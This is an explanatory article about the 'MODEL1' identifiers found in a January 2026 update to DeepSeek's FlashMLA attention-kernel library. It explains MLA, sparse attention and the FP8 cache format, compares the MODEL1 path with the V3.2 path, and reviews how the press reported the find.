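# The "MODEL1" identifiers in DeepSeek's GitHub code, January 2026

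## What is FlashMLA, and why would its code mention a model?

FlashMLA is a public code library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It contains programs that run attention on graphics processors (GPUs). Attention is the step in which a language model uses earlier parts of a text to process the current one. In January 2026, an update to the library introduced the name "MODEL1", which matched no model that DeepSeek had announced, and news outlets in several countries interpreted it as an early glimpse of the company's next system. Whether that interpretation was reasonable depends on what such a library contains and how closely its code follows the design of a particular model.

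Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, and the hedge fund High-Flyer owns it. The company publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Its best-known release is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek (2025) released on 20 January 2025 and rated on par with OpenAI's o1. A year later, the current model was DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists the experimental V3.2-Exp under 29 September 2025, V3.2 under 1 December, and then no new model until 24 April 2026.

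### Attention and the KV cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. In each layer, every token gets a query, a key and a value, each of which is a vector, or list of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. In symbols, the output is Σₛ aₛvₛ, where the weights aₛ come from applying the softmax function to the scores q·kₛ/√d, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector.

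Suppose the text so far is "The cat drank the", and the query of the last token scores 0, 2, 1 and 0 against the four keys. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of about 8%, 61%, 22% and 8%. The output is mostly the value vector of "cat" with some of "drank", which helps the model predict "milk" as the next word.

A model runs many of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model that V3.2 descends from, has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

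When the model moves on to "milk", the keys and values of "The cat drank the" stay the same. Programs that run a trained model keep them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Old queries aren't needed again, so they aren't stored. The cache can still become very large. If each of 128 heads stored a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers, one token would take up 32,768 numbers in every layer, and a long document has tens of thousands of tokens.

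### What MLA stores for each token

DeepSeek shrinks the cache with multi-head latent attention, or MLA. The model multiplies a token's internal vector by a matrix that compresses it into a "latent" vector of 512 numbers. It also uses the internal vector to compute a key of 64 numbers, which carries the token's position. The cache stores only these 576 numbers for each token, about a fifty-seventh of 32,768. All the heads share them, but each head has its own matrices for expanding the latent vector into a key and a value.

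Expanding every cached token for every head would be slow, but some algebra makes this unnecessary. If W is the matrix that expands a latent vector c into a key, the score q·(Wc) equals (Wᵀq)·c, so the program can transform the query once and compare it with the compressed vectors. It handles the values similarly, summing the latent vectors first and expanding only the result. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, documents this as the approach that moves less data and uses it to generate text token by token. The approach fixes two sizes, called head dimensions, at 576 for keys (512 plus 64) and 512 for values.

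The extra 64 numbers are needed to account for word order. Comparing a query and a key directly gives the same score wherever the two tokens are in the text. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) corrects this by rotating queries and keys through angles that grow with position, so that the score also depends on the distance between the tokens. But with this rotation, the algebraic shortcut no longer works. The score becomes q·(RWc), where the rotation R depends on the distance, so no single transformation of the query works for the whole cache.

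So DeepSeek's model rotates the short 64-number key and leaves the 512-number latent vector unrotated. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) gives the equations for this arrangement alongside its own alternative. Programmers call the rotated numbers the RoPE part of a cached entry and the others the NoPE part, for "no positional encoding".

### What sparse attention adds in V3.2

MLA shrinks each cache entry but doesn't reduce the number of entries the model has to process. With 100,000 tokens in the cache, each new token still requires 100,000 comparisons per head. V3.2 cuts that number with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this is the only architectural change from the previous model, V3.1-Terminus.

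A small component, the lightning indexer, first gives every earlier token s a relevance score for the current token t:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's own few heads j, the w's are weights that the model computes from the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs the main attention over only those. In the example above, if the model kept only two tokens and "cat" and "drank" scored highest, their weights would become 73% and 27%, and the two articles would drop out.

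At V3.2's full context of 128K tokens, the 2,048 selected entries are one in every 64. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but this takes little compute. DeepSeek first trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to match the weights of full attention, then trained the whole model for 15,000 steps with the selection switched on. The selection is therefore part of the model, and a program that runs V3.2 has to support it.

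### FP8, BF16 and scale factors

The cache also shrinks if each number in it takes less space. The BF16 format uses two bytes per number, and FP8 uses one. DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025) calculates that a single request of 128K tokens needs 8.72 GiB of cache in BF16. When V3.2 doubled the context length from 64K to 128K, DeepSeek moved most of the cache to FP8 to make room.

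One byte has only 256 possible patterns, and the largest number that DeepSeek's variant of FP8 can represent is 448. Numbers outside the format's range overflow, and very small ones round to zero. The remedy is to divide a group of numbers by a common scale factor before storing them, and to store the factor too. If the largest number in a group is 4.48, a scale factor of 0.01 turns it into 448, so the group uses the full range. A value of 0.49 in that group becomes 49, which FP8 rounds to 48. Multiplying 48 by the stored factor gives 0.48, which is close to the original value. Without the factor, the original value couldn't be recovered.

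If a whole vector shared one scaling factor, a single unusually large number would determine the scale for all the others. DeepSeek therefore uses one factor per 128 numbers, or four for the 512-number NoPE part. The 64 RoPE numbers stay in BF16 because they are sensitive to loss of precision.

### Why attention code depends on the model

A kernel is a small program, tuned to one kind of GPU, that carries out one step of a model's computation. General-purpose software can multiply matrices of almost any shape, but a fast kernel is limited to fewer shapes. Its programmer decides in advance how many numbers go into the chip's small, fast memories at once and which group of threads handles which heads.

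DeepSeek's FP8 kernel for V3.2 targets Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs, code-named SM90. On the H800, a Hopper chip, DeepSeek estimates that the matrix arithmetic for one cached token and 64 heads takes about 34 clock cycles. Converting the token's 512 FP8 numbers back to BF16 takes at least 50, so the fastest part of the chip would sit idle until the conversion finished. To avoid this, the engineers paired two groups of threads, each responsible for 64 of the 128 heads. Each group converts half of the token's numbers and sends the result to the other through a memory feature that Hopper introduced. Speed rose from 250 to 410 trillion operations per second.

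That trick relies on much of V3.2's design. A model with 64 heads, divided the same way, would have no second group to share the work with. V3.2's format also packs each token's cache entry into 656 bytes, with the scale factors at a set place, so a kernel written for it would misread a cache laid out any other way. For V3.2-Exp, vLLM supported only memory blocks of 64 tokens, partly because FlashMLA was built around that size.

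A new model with a different vector size or cache format therefore needs either a new kernel or a branch in an existing one, where the code chooses between versions. Each branch needs a label, and the model's name is the obvious choice, which is why a library of routines meant to be general mentions particular models.

### What FlashMLA contains

FlashMLA was much smaller when it came out on 24 February 2025. It was the first of five code releases in what DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) calls Open-Source Week, all of them parts of the company's own online service. DeepSeek's Jiashi Li (2025), in *FlashMLA*, described it as a single "Efficient MLA decoding kernel", and it required Hopper GPUs. Decoding is the stage in which a model writes its answer token by token. It follows prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once.

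The library grew over the year, as the news list in DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* documentation records:

| Date (2025) | Addition |
|---|---|
| 22 April | A decoding kernel 5% to 15% faster on workloads limited by arithmetic |
| 1 August | Kernels from Nvidia for ordinary multi-head attention on SM100, the data-centre version of its newer Blackwell generation |
| 29 September | Sparse attention kernels for prefill and decoding, released with V3.2-Exp |

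By then the documentation described FlashMLA as the library "powering the DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp models". The mention of a model in January 2026 was therefore new only in that the model was unknown.

The library covers attention and very little else. Another program has to supply the queries, the cache and, for sparse attention, a list of the entries to read; the kernel returns the weighted sum. The kernels for the indexer, which produces that list, are in a different library, DeepGEMM, according to DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model card. The model's weights are hosted separately on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. FlashMLA also has no training pipeline and no code for the expert layers, the sets of sub-networks from which the model picks a few for each token. Nvidia's contribution does include a backward pass, which training uses to calculate how to adjust the weights, so the library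 is not only for running finished models. But a reader couldn't determine a model's total size, training data or abilities from code like this.

### Why the code may come before the model

To offer a model on release day, a company needs working kernels beforehand, and so do outside projects that want to support it. Two such projects, SGLang (2025) and vLLM, announced "Day 0" support for V3.2-Exp. In its announcement, vLLM's team wrote that it had checked accuracy on "a previous version of the model weights", which suggests that DeepSeek gave the team access before the public release.

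In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp so that other people's software would be ready for the main model, V3.2, which uses a non-standard form of attention that requires custom code. This is his inference from public information, but it is consistent with the release of V3.2 two months later with exactly the same architecture. DeepSeek gave a different reason, which was to test ways of processing long contexts more efficiently. It also called V3.2-Exp an "intermediate step toward our next-generation architecture", so by the end of September 2025 it had said publicly that another architecture was on the way.

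None of this shows that DeepSeek habitually publishes kernels early. It must have had the sparse attention code before 29 September, but it released that code and V3.2-Exp on the same day.

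## What did DeepSeek publish in January 2026, and where did MODEL1 appear?

In January 2026, DeepSeek published kernels ahead of a new model, in an update to FlashMLA. The update added a second path through the sparse attention code, labeled MODEL1, next to the path labeled V32. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have announced the update. When a mirror site copied DeepSeek's README (the introductory page of a code repository) in April, the newest item in the README's news list was still the sparse attention release of 29 September 2025.

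### The commits and their dates

FlashMLA is on the code-hosting site GitHub, which records each set of changes as a commit. A commit has a title, an author and a long identifier, which programmers usually shorten to its first seven characters. Software computes the identifier from the commit's contents, so it doesn't show which of two commits came first. For that, one needs the repository's history. RepoPilot's *deepseek-ai/FlashMLA* (2026), an automatic summary from 9 May, includes the ten latest commits. Three of them matter here, oldest first:

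| Commit | Title | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 082094b | Multiple updates and refactorings (#150) | interestingLSY |
| c741387 | `Add missing include<span>` | Jiashi Li |
| 48c6dc4 | nits | interestingLSY |

The first of these very probably introduced MODEL1. The number 150 refers to a pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits to be merged together. No other commit in the list looks like a candidate. The four before this one have titles about README edits, formatting and an error message, and the three after "nits" are small fixes to existing kernels. This is an inference, because a commit's title may not mention everything it changed.

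Much of the update was probably unrelated to a new model. The library's Python code shows signs of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing its results. Programmers used to call one function to plan how the GPU would divide up the work, then pass the plan to the attention function. In Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a third-party copy from 18 February, the planning function returns an empty object and the first attention call fills it in. The planning function still accepts arguments it no longer needs so that existing programs keep working.

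RepoPilot's list has no dates, so the timing comes from press reports. Three outlets wrote about the code on 21 January, so it was public by then. An article from the certification company AI CERTs dates the discovery to 20 January and the changes to 20 or 21 January. It is a weak source because it treats a speed of 660 trillion operations per second as part of the new material, although DeepSeek had announced that figure in April 2025.

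The 20 January date does fit the other coverage, though. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, linked the disclosure to the first anniversary of R1, which fell on that day. Time zones could also explain a one-day difference, since the evening of 20 January in America was already 21 January in China. But the coverage only shows when people noticed the code, which may have been uploaded to GitHub some days earlier.

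### Who noticed it

None of the reporters named who discovered MODEL1. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) credits only "developers". Gülen credits members of LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers, with an analysis of the update. So people on that forum had read the code by 21 January, but they may not have been the first.

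Chinese readers also examined the code. PaperAgent, an account that covers AI research, went through one of the commits. Data Party THU, the platform of a big data research centre at Tsinghua University, published an analysis that its author had produced with Google's Gemini model. Both articles survive as condensed, undated reposts, so it is unclear whether they appeared before or after the Reddit discussion.

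### The 28 mentions and 114 files

According to Gülen, the identifier "appears 28 times across 114 files within the repository". GMT8 Press' *DeepSeek's new model MODEL1 exposed* (2026), a short news item, gives the same two numbers in almost the same words. The two items probably share a source, so their agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right. Neither explains what the 114 files are.

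The most literal reading, that all 114 files contain the word, is impossible because it would require at least 114 mentions. The mentions are concentrated in fewer files. In a copy of the C++ code that a user stored on Hugging Face in March, the single file that launches sparse decoding contains MODEL1 at least eight times.

So 114 is either the number of files that the update changed or the number that somebody searched. The first seems more likely. GitHub displays the number of changed files on a commit's page, so a reader who searched that page for MODEL1 would have found both figures. A commit that reorganised a good part of the library could easily have changed 114 files. But this is a guess about how somebody counted.

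Another report put the number of mentions at 28 to 31. The range could reflect different search methods, since some searches ignore capitalization, and some count matching lines while others count every occurrence. A later commit also apparently deleted some of the mentions, which would change the total. It is unknown which of these, if any, explains the range.

### How the label works

C++, the language of FlashMLA's main interface to its kernels, lets a programmer define a type with a short, fixed list of allowed values. Hugging Face's *flash-mla / csrc /params.h*, a copy of a file that other parts of the library share, defines a type called ModelType with exactly two values, V32 and MODEL1. Names elsewhere in the code follow the same pattern:

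| Where | Names | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameter file | V32, MODEL1 | The two values of ModelType |
| Sparse decoding code | V32_KVCACHE_FORMAT, MODEL1_KVCACHE_FORMAT | Cache formats that a kernel can support |
| Test code | V32_FP8Sparse, MODEL1_FP8Sparse | Cache layouts to test the kernels with |

The test names come from another file in a copy on Hugging Face. In all three places, MODEL1 appears directly beside V32 as an alternative to it.

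A program that wants to use the new path never has to mention MODEL1. The function that starts sparse decoding has no input for a model's name and works out the label from the size of the vectors, as the March copy on Hugging Face shows:

1. The function reads the length of the query vectors, which is also the length of the keys. If this is neither 576 nor 512, it stops with an error.
2. It checks that each cache entry has the right number of bytes for that length, which is 656 for V32's format and 584 for MODEL1's.
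3. It sets ModelType to V32 if the length is 576, and to MODEL1 if the length is 512.
4. It makes a list of the features that this job needs. The list includes the cache format that goes with the label, the number of heads (64 or 128) and any optional features that the caller has switched on.
5. It picks a kernel to suit the GPU and, on Blackwell chips, the number of heads and the vector length. Then it runs the kernel.

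The label selects a path through the code, and the function sets it from the shape of its inputs, without access to any model's weights. If a programmer fills each head of a 128-head query with 512 random numbers, and fills a cache of the right shape with more random numbers, the function will set the label to MODEL1 and return a correctly computed but meaningless result. If the programmer lengthens the vectors to 576 and changes the cache to match, the label becomes V32.

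The code would therefore run any model with 576-number keys and the older cache format as V32, and any model with 512-number keys and the newer format as MODEL1, whoever built it. DeepSeek's engineers evidently had particular models in mind when they chose the names, but the rule depends only on sizes.

A second file, `csrc/api/common.h`, apparently contains the same pairing. According to Data Party THU's *What DeepSeek’s Secret “Model1” Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM*, the file has one branch for V32 with a length of 576 and another for MODEL1 with 512. The Gemini-assisted article wrongly splits V32's 576 numbers into 128 and 448, where DeepSeek's documentation has 64 and 512, but it agrees with the code on the pairing.

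MODEL1 was a "branch" only in the sense that it was an option inside the same files that ran V3.2. The word can mislead because programmers also use it for a parallel version of a whole repository, often one where they try out unfinished work, and AI CERTs mentions sceptics who pointed out that "branch names" don't guarantee a product.

### What happened to the documentation

Most users call FlashMLA from Python, through functions in `flash_mla_interface.py`, where comments explain what each function expects. In a March copy on Hugging Face, the comments cover DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2, with their 576-number keys and 656-byte cache entries, but MODEL1 does not appear in them. The 18 February copy has the same wording.

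MODEL1 had appeared earlier in `flash_mla_interface.py`. AI-Radar's undated news item, *DeepSeek working on a new model?*, reports the mention in that file. The evidence for what happened next comes mainly from PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update*, which links to commit 48c6dc426f045cb7743b18f5c7329f35f1b7ed79 and describes it as the change that added MODEL1 to the file.

The details in the article suggest that commit 48c6dc4 removed references to MODEL1 rather than adding them. PaperAgent reports that the function "no longer hard-codes" the phrase "MODEL1-specific" but keeps the parameters for an extra cache, and that some comments about head dimensions are gone. Deletions would also fit the order of the commits, since 48c6dc4 comes two places after the big update. The mix-up would be easy to make because GitHub shows deleted lines alongside added ones, so someone looking for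 MODEL1 on that page could have found it in text that DeepSeek was removing.

Most likely, commit 082094b put MODEL1 into both the C++ code and the Python comments, and 48c6dc4 then removed it from the comments. The second step is not certain, because PaperAgent's text is a condensed repost and gives the size of a MODEL1 cache entry as 576 bytes, while the code requires 584. However, the February copy shows that the name was gone from the Python file within four weeks of the first news reports.

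The commit's title, "Nits," is programmers' slang for trivial corrections and doesn't give the reason for the edit. DeepSeek didn't explain it either, so the reason could have been anything from routine tidying to second thoughts about the name.

The edit didn't remove every trace of MODEL1. The C++ code still contained the label in March, and the Python comments still explained how to supply an extra cache, but without connecting it to any model. The Python function also passes queries on without checking their length, so a programmer could still use it to reach the MODEL1 path, even though its comments covered only the older models.

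The README in the April mirror does not mention MODEL1 and gives only the 656-byte format, but there is no sign that the README ever included the name.

All these copies date from the first months of 2026, and DeepSeek has changed the library since. On 28 November, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported new and faster FlashMLA kernels for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips (*DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升*), so the current files may look quite different.

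## How does the code treat MODEL1 differently from V3.2?

FlashMLA runs the same basic calculation for both models, but on the MODEL1 path the keys are shorter, the cache entries are more compact, and there is a separate kernel for 128 heads on Blackwell GPUs. Some optional features also seem to have been written for MODEL1, although most work for V32 too.

The label matters only in decoding. In the shared parameter file on Hugging Face, the decoding settings include a ModelType, but the prefill settings don't. Prefill kernels receive keys and values as plain BF16 numbers, so they need the vector length but not the FP8 cache format. The file *flash-mla/csrc/api/common.h* has separate switches for vector length and model type.

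### Vector sizes

In V32, the kernel uses all 576 numbers of a cache entry as the key but only the first 512 as the value, leaving out the 64 that RoPE rotates.

A MODEL1 entry holds 512 numbers, 448 unrotated and 64 rotated. As it does for V3.2, the kernel uses the whole entry as the key and the first 512 numbers as the value. Because a MODEL1 entry has only 512 numbers, the key and the value are the same vector, and the value includes the 64 rotated numbers that encode position.

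In V32, the rotation affects only how much weight a token gets, while in MODEL1 it also affects what the token adds to the output. If one pair of the numbers that RoPE rotates starts as (1, 0) and turns by 30° per position, it becomes (0.87, 0.5) at position 1 and (0, 1) at position 3. In MODEL1, the same token would then add different numbers to the output at different positions, even if its weight were the same.

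That could be a nuisance, because the point of RoPE is to make attention depend on the distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions. A model can repair it by turning the finished sum back through the current token's angle. If R(s) is the rotation for position s, and t is the position of the current token, then

R(−t) · Σₛ aₛR(s)vₛ = Σₛ aₛR(s−t)vₛ

and the right-hand side contains only distances. In the example, a current token at position 4 would turn the sum back by 120°. The word at position 3 would end up at −30° and the word at position 1 at −90°, which correspond to distances of one and three tokens. FlashMLA doesn't perform this step. It returns the plain sum, so a model that needed the correction would have to apply it afterwards.

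This overlap between keys and values is probably what some reports called "Value Vector Position Awareness". Gülen listed it as a new feature of MODEL1, and Data Party THU described it as a mechanism to keep information about position from fading in long texts. The phrase doesn't appear in the decoding function or the parameter file. There is also no separate mechanism it could refer to, because the effect follows from taking the first 512 numbers of a 512-number vector. The code contains no explanation of the effect's purpose.

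Two other descriptions of the vector sizes were misleading. Gülen wrote that MODEL1 was "reverting" to a dimension of 512, but FlashMLA's documentation gives 576 for V3, V3.1 and V3.2, so that series had no earlier 512-dimension key to revert to. PaperAgent reported that the update had locked the head dimension at 512. That is true of the MODEL1 path, but the same function still accepts 576-dimension keys.

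The smaller size saves a little computation. DeepSeek's estimate of 34 clock cycles for V3.2's matrix arithmetic comes from 64 × (576 + 512) × 2 / 4,096, and replacing 576 with 512 gives 32 cycles for MODEL1. Converting 448 FP8 numbers instead of 512 would take about 44 cycles, down from 50, if the conversion used the same instructions. Conversion would still take longer than the matrix arithmetic, so MODEL1 has the same bottleneck on Hopper as V3.2.

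### The size of a cache entry

The required sizes of 656 and 584 bytes break down as follows:

- **V32:** 512 bytes of FP8 numbers + 128 bytes for the RoPE part + 16 bytes of scale factors = 656 bytes
- **MODEL1:** 448 bytes of FP8 numbers + 128 bytes for the RoPE part + 7 bytes of scale factors + 1 spare byte = 584 bytes

MODEL1 and V3.2 both store the RoPE part as 64 BF16 numbers at two bytes each. MODEL1 saves 72 bytes overall, 64 of them by storing fewer unrotated numbers. The other 8 come from the scale factors, which take less space in total even though MODEL1 has more of them.

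V32's four scale factors are ordinary 32-bit numbers that take four bytes each. MODEL1 has seven, one for every 64 numbers, and each takes one byte. They fit in a byte because each factor is a power of two, so only the exponent needs to be stored. vLLM, whose cache for DeepSeek-V4 has the same layout, recovers the factor by subtracting 127 from the stored byte and raising two to the result.

In the earlier example of a group whose largest number is 4.48, the ideal scale factor was 0.01. MODEL1 can't store 0.01, so DeepSeek's test code rounds it up to the next power of two, 1/64 or about 0.0156, and stores it as the byte 121. Rounding down would push the largest number past FP8's limit of 448. Dividing 0.49 by 1/64 gives 31.36, which FP8 rounds to 32, and multiplying back gives 0.5. With the factor of 0.01, the result was 0.48. The error is 0.01 in both cases, so rounding the factor doesn't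 reduce accuracy for this number.

Powers of two also simplify the conversion back to BF16. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so the product of an FP8 number and such a factor normally fits in BF16 exactly. The test code therefore does MODEL1's multiplication in BF16, while it uses 32-bit numbers for V32. It also rounds V32's factors to powers of two, although V32's format can store any 32-bit value.

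Smaller groups limit the damage from unusually large numbers, because each outlier sets the scale for 63 other numbers in MODEL1 rather than 127 in V32. Suppose a group contains 0.0002 and its largest member is 100. The scale factor is then 0.25, and 0.0002 divided by 0.25 is so small that FP8 rounds it to zero. If the 100 is in a different group and the largest member of this one is 1, the scale factor is 1/256 and 0.0002 is recovered as about 0.000198.

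Another possible reason for the change is that a vector of 448 numbers divides evenly into seven groups of 64 but not into groups of 128.

The test code sets aside eight bytes for each token's seven scale factors but uses only the first seven bytes. The spare byte is unexplained in the code but is most likely padding, because computers handle data more easily in blocks of eight bytes than in blocks of seven.

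### Where the scale factors go

The two formats also put the scale factors in different places. Both divide the cache into blocks of tokens, with 64 tokens per block by default in the tests. In V32, each token's entry contains its FP8 numbers, then its scale factors, then its RoPE part. In MODEL1, a block begins with the FP8 and RoPE numbers of all its tokens, at 576 bytes per token, followed by the scale factors for the whole block, at eight bytes per token.

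Although a MODEL1 entry takes 584 bytes in total, the second token's numbers start at byte 576 of the block. A program that read them from byte 584 would get the wrong data.

For a block of 64 tokens, the numbers take 36,864 bytes and the scale factors 512, for a total of 37,376. The test code rounds the block up to the next multiple of 576, which is 37,440, or 585 bytes per token. As a result, every token's numbers start at a multiple of 576 bytes from the beginning of the cache. This probably helps the GPU fetch tokens from scattered places, as sparse attention requires, but the tests contain no explanation.

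### The published figure of 576 bytes

PaperAgent lists 576 bytes for a MODEL1 entry and 656 for a V3.2 entry, but only the V3.2 figure includes the scale factors. Without scale factors, a V3.2 entry takes 640 bytes and a MODEL1 entry takes 576. With them, the sizes are 656 and 584 bytes, so the MODEL1 entry is 11% smaller, not 12% as PaperAgent's figures imply.

The number 576 has a basis in DeepSeek's own code. When the decoding tests estimate how much data the GPU has moved, they count 656 bytes for each V32 entry and 576 for each MODEL1 entry, but this is only a shortcut in a speed calculation. A V32 key is also 576 numbers long, so 576 can mean a count of numbers for V32 or a count of bytes for MODEL1.

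PaperAgent's breakdown of the older format has a larger error. It gives 128 bytes of data, 16 bytes of scale factors and 128 bytes for the RoPE part, which add up to 272 bytes, not 656. The data part should be 512 bytes.

### What the saving comes to

At V3.2's full context of 128K tokens, or 131,072, one layer needs this much memory:

- **V32:** 131,072 × 656 bytes = 82 MiB
- **MODEL1:** 131,072 × 584 bytes = 73 MiB

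The padding at the end of each block adds about an eighth of a MiB to MODEL1's total. With 61 layers, as in V3.2, the cache would take up about 4.9 GiB in the older format and 4.3 GiB in the newer one. The code doesn't specify how many layers MODEL1 has, so the 4.3 GiB figure is only an illustration.

The switch from BF16 to FP8, which V3.2 had already made, saves much more memory than the step from V32's 82 MiB per layer to MODEL1's 73 MiB. In BF16, one layer would need 144 MiB with V32's vectors and 128 MiB with MODEL1's. The reduction from 82 MiB to 73 MiB would not on its own make much longer contexts practical.

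The calculation assumes one cache entry per token in every layer. FlashMLA doesn't check this and can't detect how many tokens of text each entry represents. A model that stored fewer entries than tokens would save far more memory than the format does.

### The attention sink

The decoding function has several optional inputs besides the queries and the cache. One is an attention sink, a single number for each head that takes up part of the attention weight.

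Because ordinary softmax weights add up to one, a head that finds nothing relevant in the text still has to spread its full weight over the tokens, and so adds something irrelevant to the output. The sink adds an extra term to the denominator. If xₛ is the score of token s and z is the sink, the output becomes

Σₛ exp(xₛ)vₛ / (exp(z) + Σₛ exp(xₛ))

In the earlier example, the weights for "The cat drank the" were about 8%, 61%, 22% and 8%. With a sink of 2, they fall to 5%, 38%, 14% and 5%, a total of 62%. The remaining 38% goes to the sink, which adds nothing to the head's output. If all the scores were much lower than the sink, the head's output would be close to zero.

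The sink shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so the kernel can compute attention as usual and rescale the result at the end. The documentation describes this rescaling as multiplying the output by exp(L) / (exp(L) + exp(z)), where L is the logarithm of the ordinary denominator and z is the sink value. A sink value of minus infinity has no effect, and plus infinity turns the output into zeros.

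### The extra cache and the variable number of entries

The extra KV cache is a second cache that the kernel can read together with the main one. It has its own list of entries to read, and its block size can differ from the main cache's, but its entries must have the same format.

The kernel applies one softmax to the entries from both caches. If the main list contained "cat" and "drank", and the extra list contained the two articles, the weights would be the same 8%, 61%, 22% and 8% as if all four tokens had been in a single cache. This differs from running attention twice and adding the results, because all the entries share one total weight. The code doesn't specify what a model should keep in the second cache.

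Another option lets the number of selected entries vary. The list of entries has a fixed length, but some requests in a batch may not need all of it. If the list has room for 512 entries and a text is only 300 tokens long, 212 places are unused. A program can mark them as empty, but the kernel still spends time on them. If the length is set to 300, the kernel stops after the first 300 entries. Decoding uses one length for each request and a separate one for the extra cache, while prefill uses one for each token.

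None of these options is exclusive to MODEL1, since the Hopper kernel and the 64-head Blackwell kernel support all of them in both cache formats. A programmer could run V3.2's format with an attention sink and an extra cache, whether or not any model needs that combination.

DeepSeek separates the two models more sharply in its tests. In the main correctness tests for decoding, it tries the extra cache and the variable length with 512-number keys, for which the function always selects MODEL1, but not with 576-number keys. This fits PaperAgent's report that the phrase "MODEL1-specific" had disappeared from the Python file while the inputs for the extra cache remained. DeepSeek probably added the extra cache for MODEL1 and wrote the kernels generally enough to cover V32 as well.

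The evidence is weaker for the other two options, the attention sink and the variable length. The prefill tests use them with both key sizes, so neither can be attributed to MODEL1 alone.

### Heads and GPUs

Sparse decoding works with 64 or 128 query heads, on both Hopper (SM90) and Blackwell (SM100) GPUs. Both cache formats work in all of these combinations, but the kernels differ:

| GPU | Heads | V32 | MODEL1 |
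|---|---|---|---|
| SM90 | 64 or 128 | General kernel | General kernel |
| SM100 | 64 | 64-head kernel | 64-head kernel |
| SM100 | 128 | 64-head kernel, run twice | Dedicated 128-head kernel |

Where the table lists the same kernel for both formats, the compiler builds a separate version for each from the same source code.

The last row shows the one real difference in hardware support. For V3.2, which has 128 heads, a Blackwell GPU runs the 64-head kernel twice, once on each half of the heads. All the heads use the same cache entries, so the second run reads and converts the same data again. For MODEL1, DeepSeek wrote a kernel that handles all 128 heads together, and it accepts only 512-number keys and the MODEL1 format. If the function sent it a V32 cache, a check in *flash-mla/csrc/api/common.h* would print the kernel's missing features and stop the program.

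The dedicated kernel is in a folder called `fwd_for_small_topk`, which suggests that DeepSeek designed it for short lists of selected entries. The speed tests for prefill point the same way:

| Key size | Heads | Selected entries | Longest text tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 128 | 2,048 | 131,072 tokens |
| 512 | 64 | 512 | 65,536 tokens |
| 512 | 128 | 1,024 | 65,536 tokens |

The first row matches V3.2. The other two use the key size that selects MODEL1 in decoding, with half or a quarter as many selected entries. If decoding used the same numbers, selecting fewer entries would reduce the data read far more than the new cache format does. For each new token, V3.2 reads 1,312 KiB per layer (2,048 entries of 656 bytes). Reading 1,024 MODEL1 entries would take 584 KiB, and reading 512 would take 292 KiB, not counting anything in the extra cache.

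Support for 64 heads doesn't by itself imply a model with 64 heads, because a program can divide a 128-head model between two GPUs, with 64 heads on each. But dividing the model wouldn't change the number of selected entries, so the last two rows look more like two different configurations than one model on different numbers of GPUs. The longest text in a speed test is a weaker clue, because it is only a length someone chose to measure, not a limit on the model.

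The code supported Blackwell before the MODEL1 update. Nvidia had contributed kernels for SM100, the Blackwell architecture, in August 2025, and the V32 path also runs on Blackwell. Gülen, however, described Blackwell as "forthcoming" and its support as part of the update. Data Party THU cited a function named `FMHACutlassSM100FwdRun` as a sign of preparation for MODEL1, but the name suggests ordinary multi-head attention, so the function probably belongs to Nvidia's earlier contribution. The dedicated 128-head kernel is better evidence, because DeepSeek wrote it for the MODEL1 format and left V3.2 with the slower arrangement.

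### V32 and MODEL1 compared

| | V32 | MODEL1 |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 576 numbers (512 + 64 RoPE) | 512 numbers (448 + 64 RoPE) |
| Value | 512 numbers, without the RoPE part | 512 numbers, including the RoPE part |
| Scale factors | 4, each covering 128 numbers | 7, each covering 64 numbers |
| Size of a scale factor | 4 bytes | 1 byte, powers of two only |
| Position of scale factors | Inside each token's entry | At the end of each block |
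| Cache entry | 656 bytes | 584 bytes |
| One layer at 131,072 tokens | 82 MiB | 73 MiB |
| Attention sink | Supported | Supported |
| Extra cache in decoding | Supported, but not in the main tests | Supported and tested |
| Variable number of entries in decoding | Supported, but not in the main tests | Supported and tested |
| 128 heads on SM100 | Two runs of a 64-head kernel | One dedicated kernel |

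## How did the media report MODEL1, and what did DeepSeek say?

News outlets reported few of these details. Most of the reports on 21 January 2026 said that MODEL1 appeared separately from V32, that the two differed in cache layout, sparsity and FP8 decoding, and that DeepSeek would probably release a new flagship model, V4, in mid-February. The February date came from a news report on 9 January, twelve days before the first articles about MODEL1, and not from the GitHub code.

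### The source of the mid-February date

The Information, a technology news site, first reported DeepSeek's plan to release V4. It cited two people with direct knowledge, who expected the model "in the coming weeks" and described it as strong at coding. In early tests by DeepSeek employees on internal benchmarks, V4 had beaten Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models at coding.

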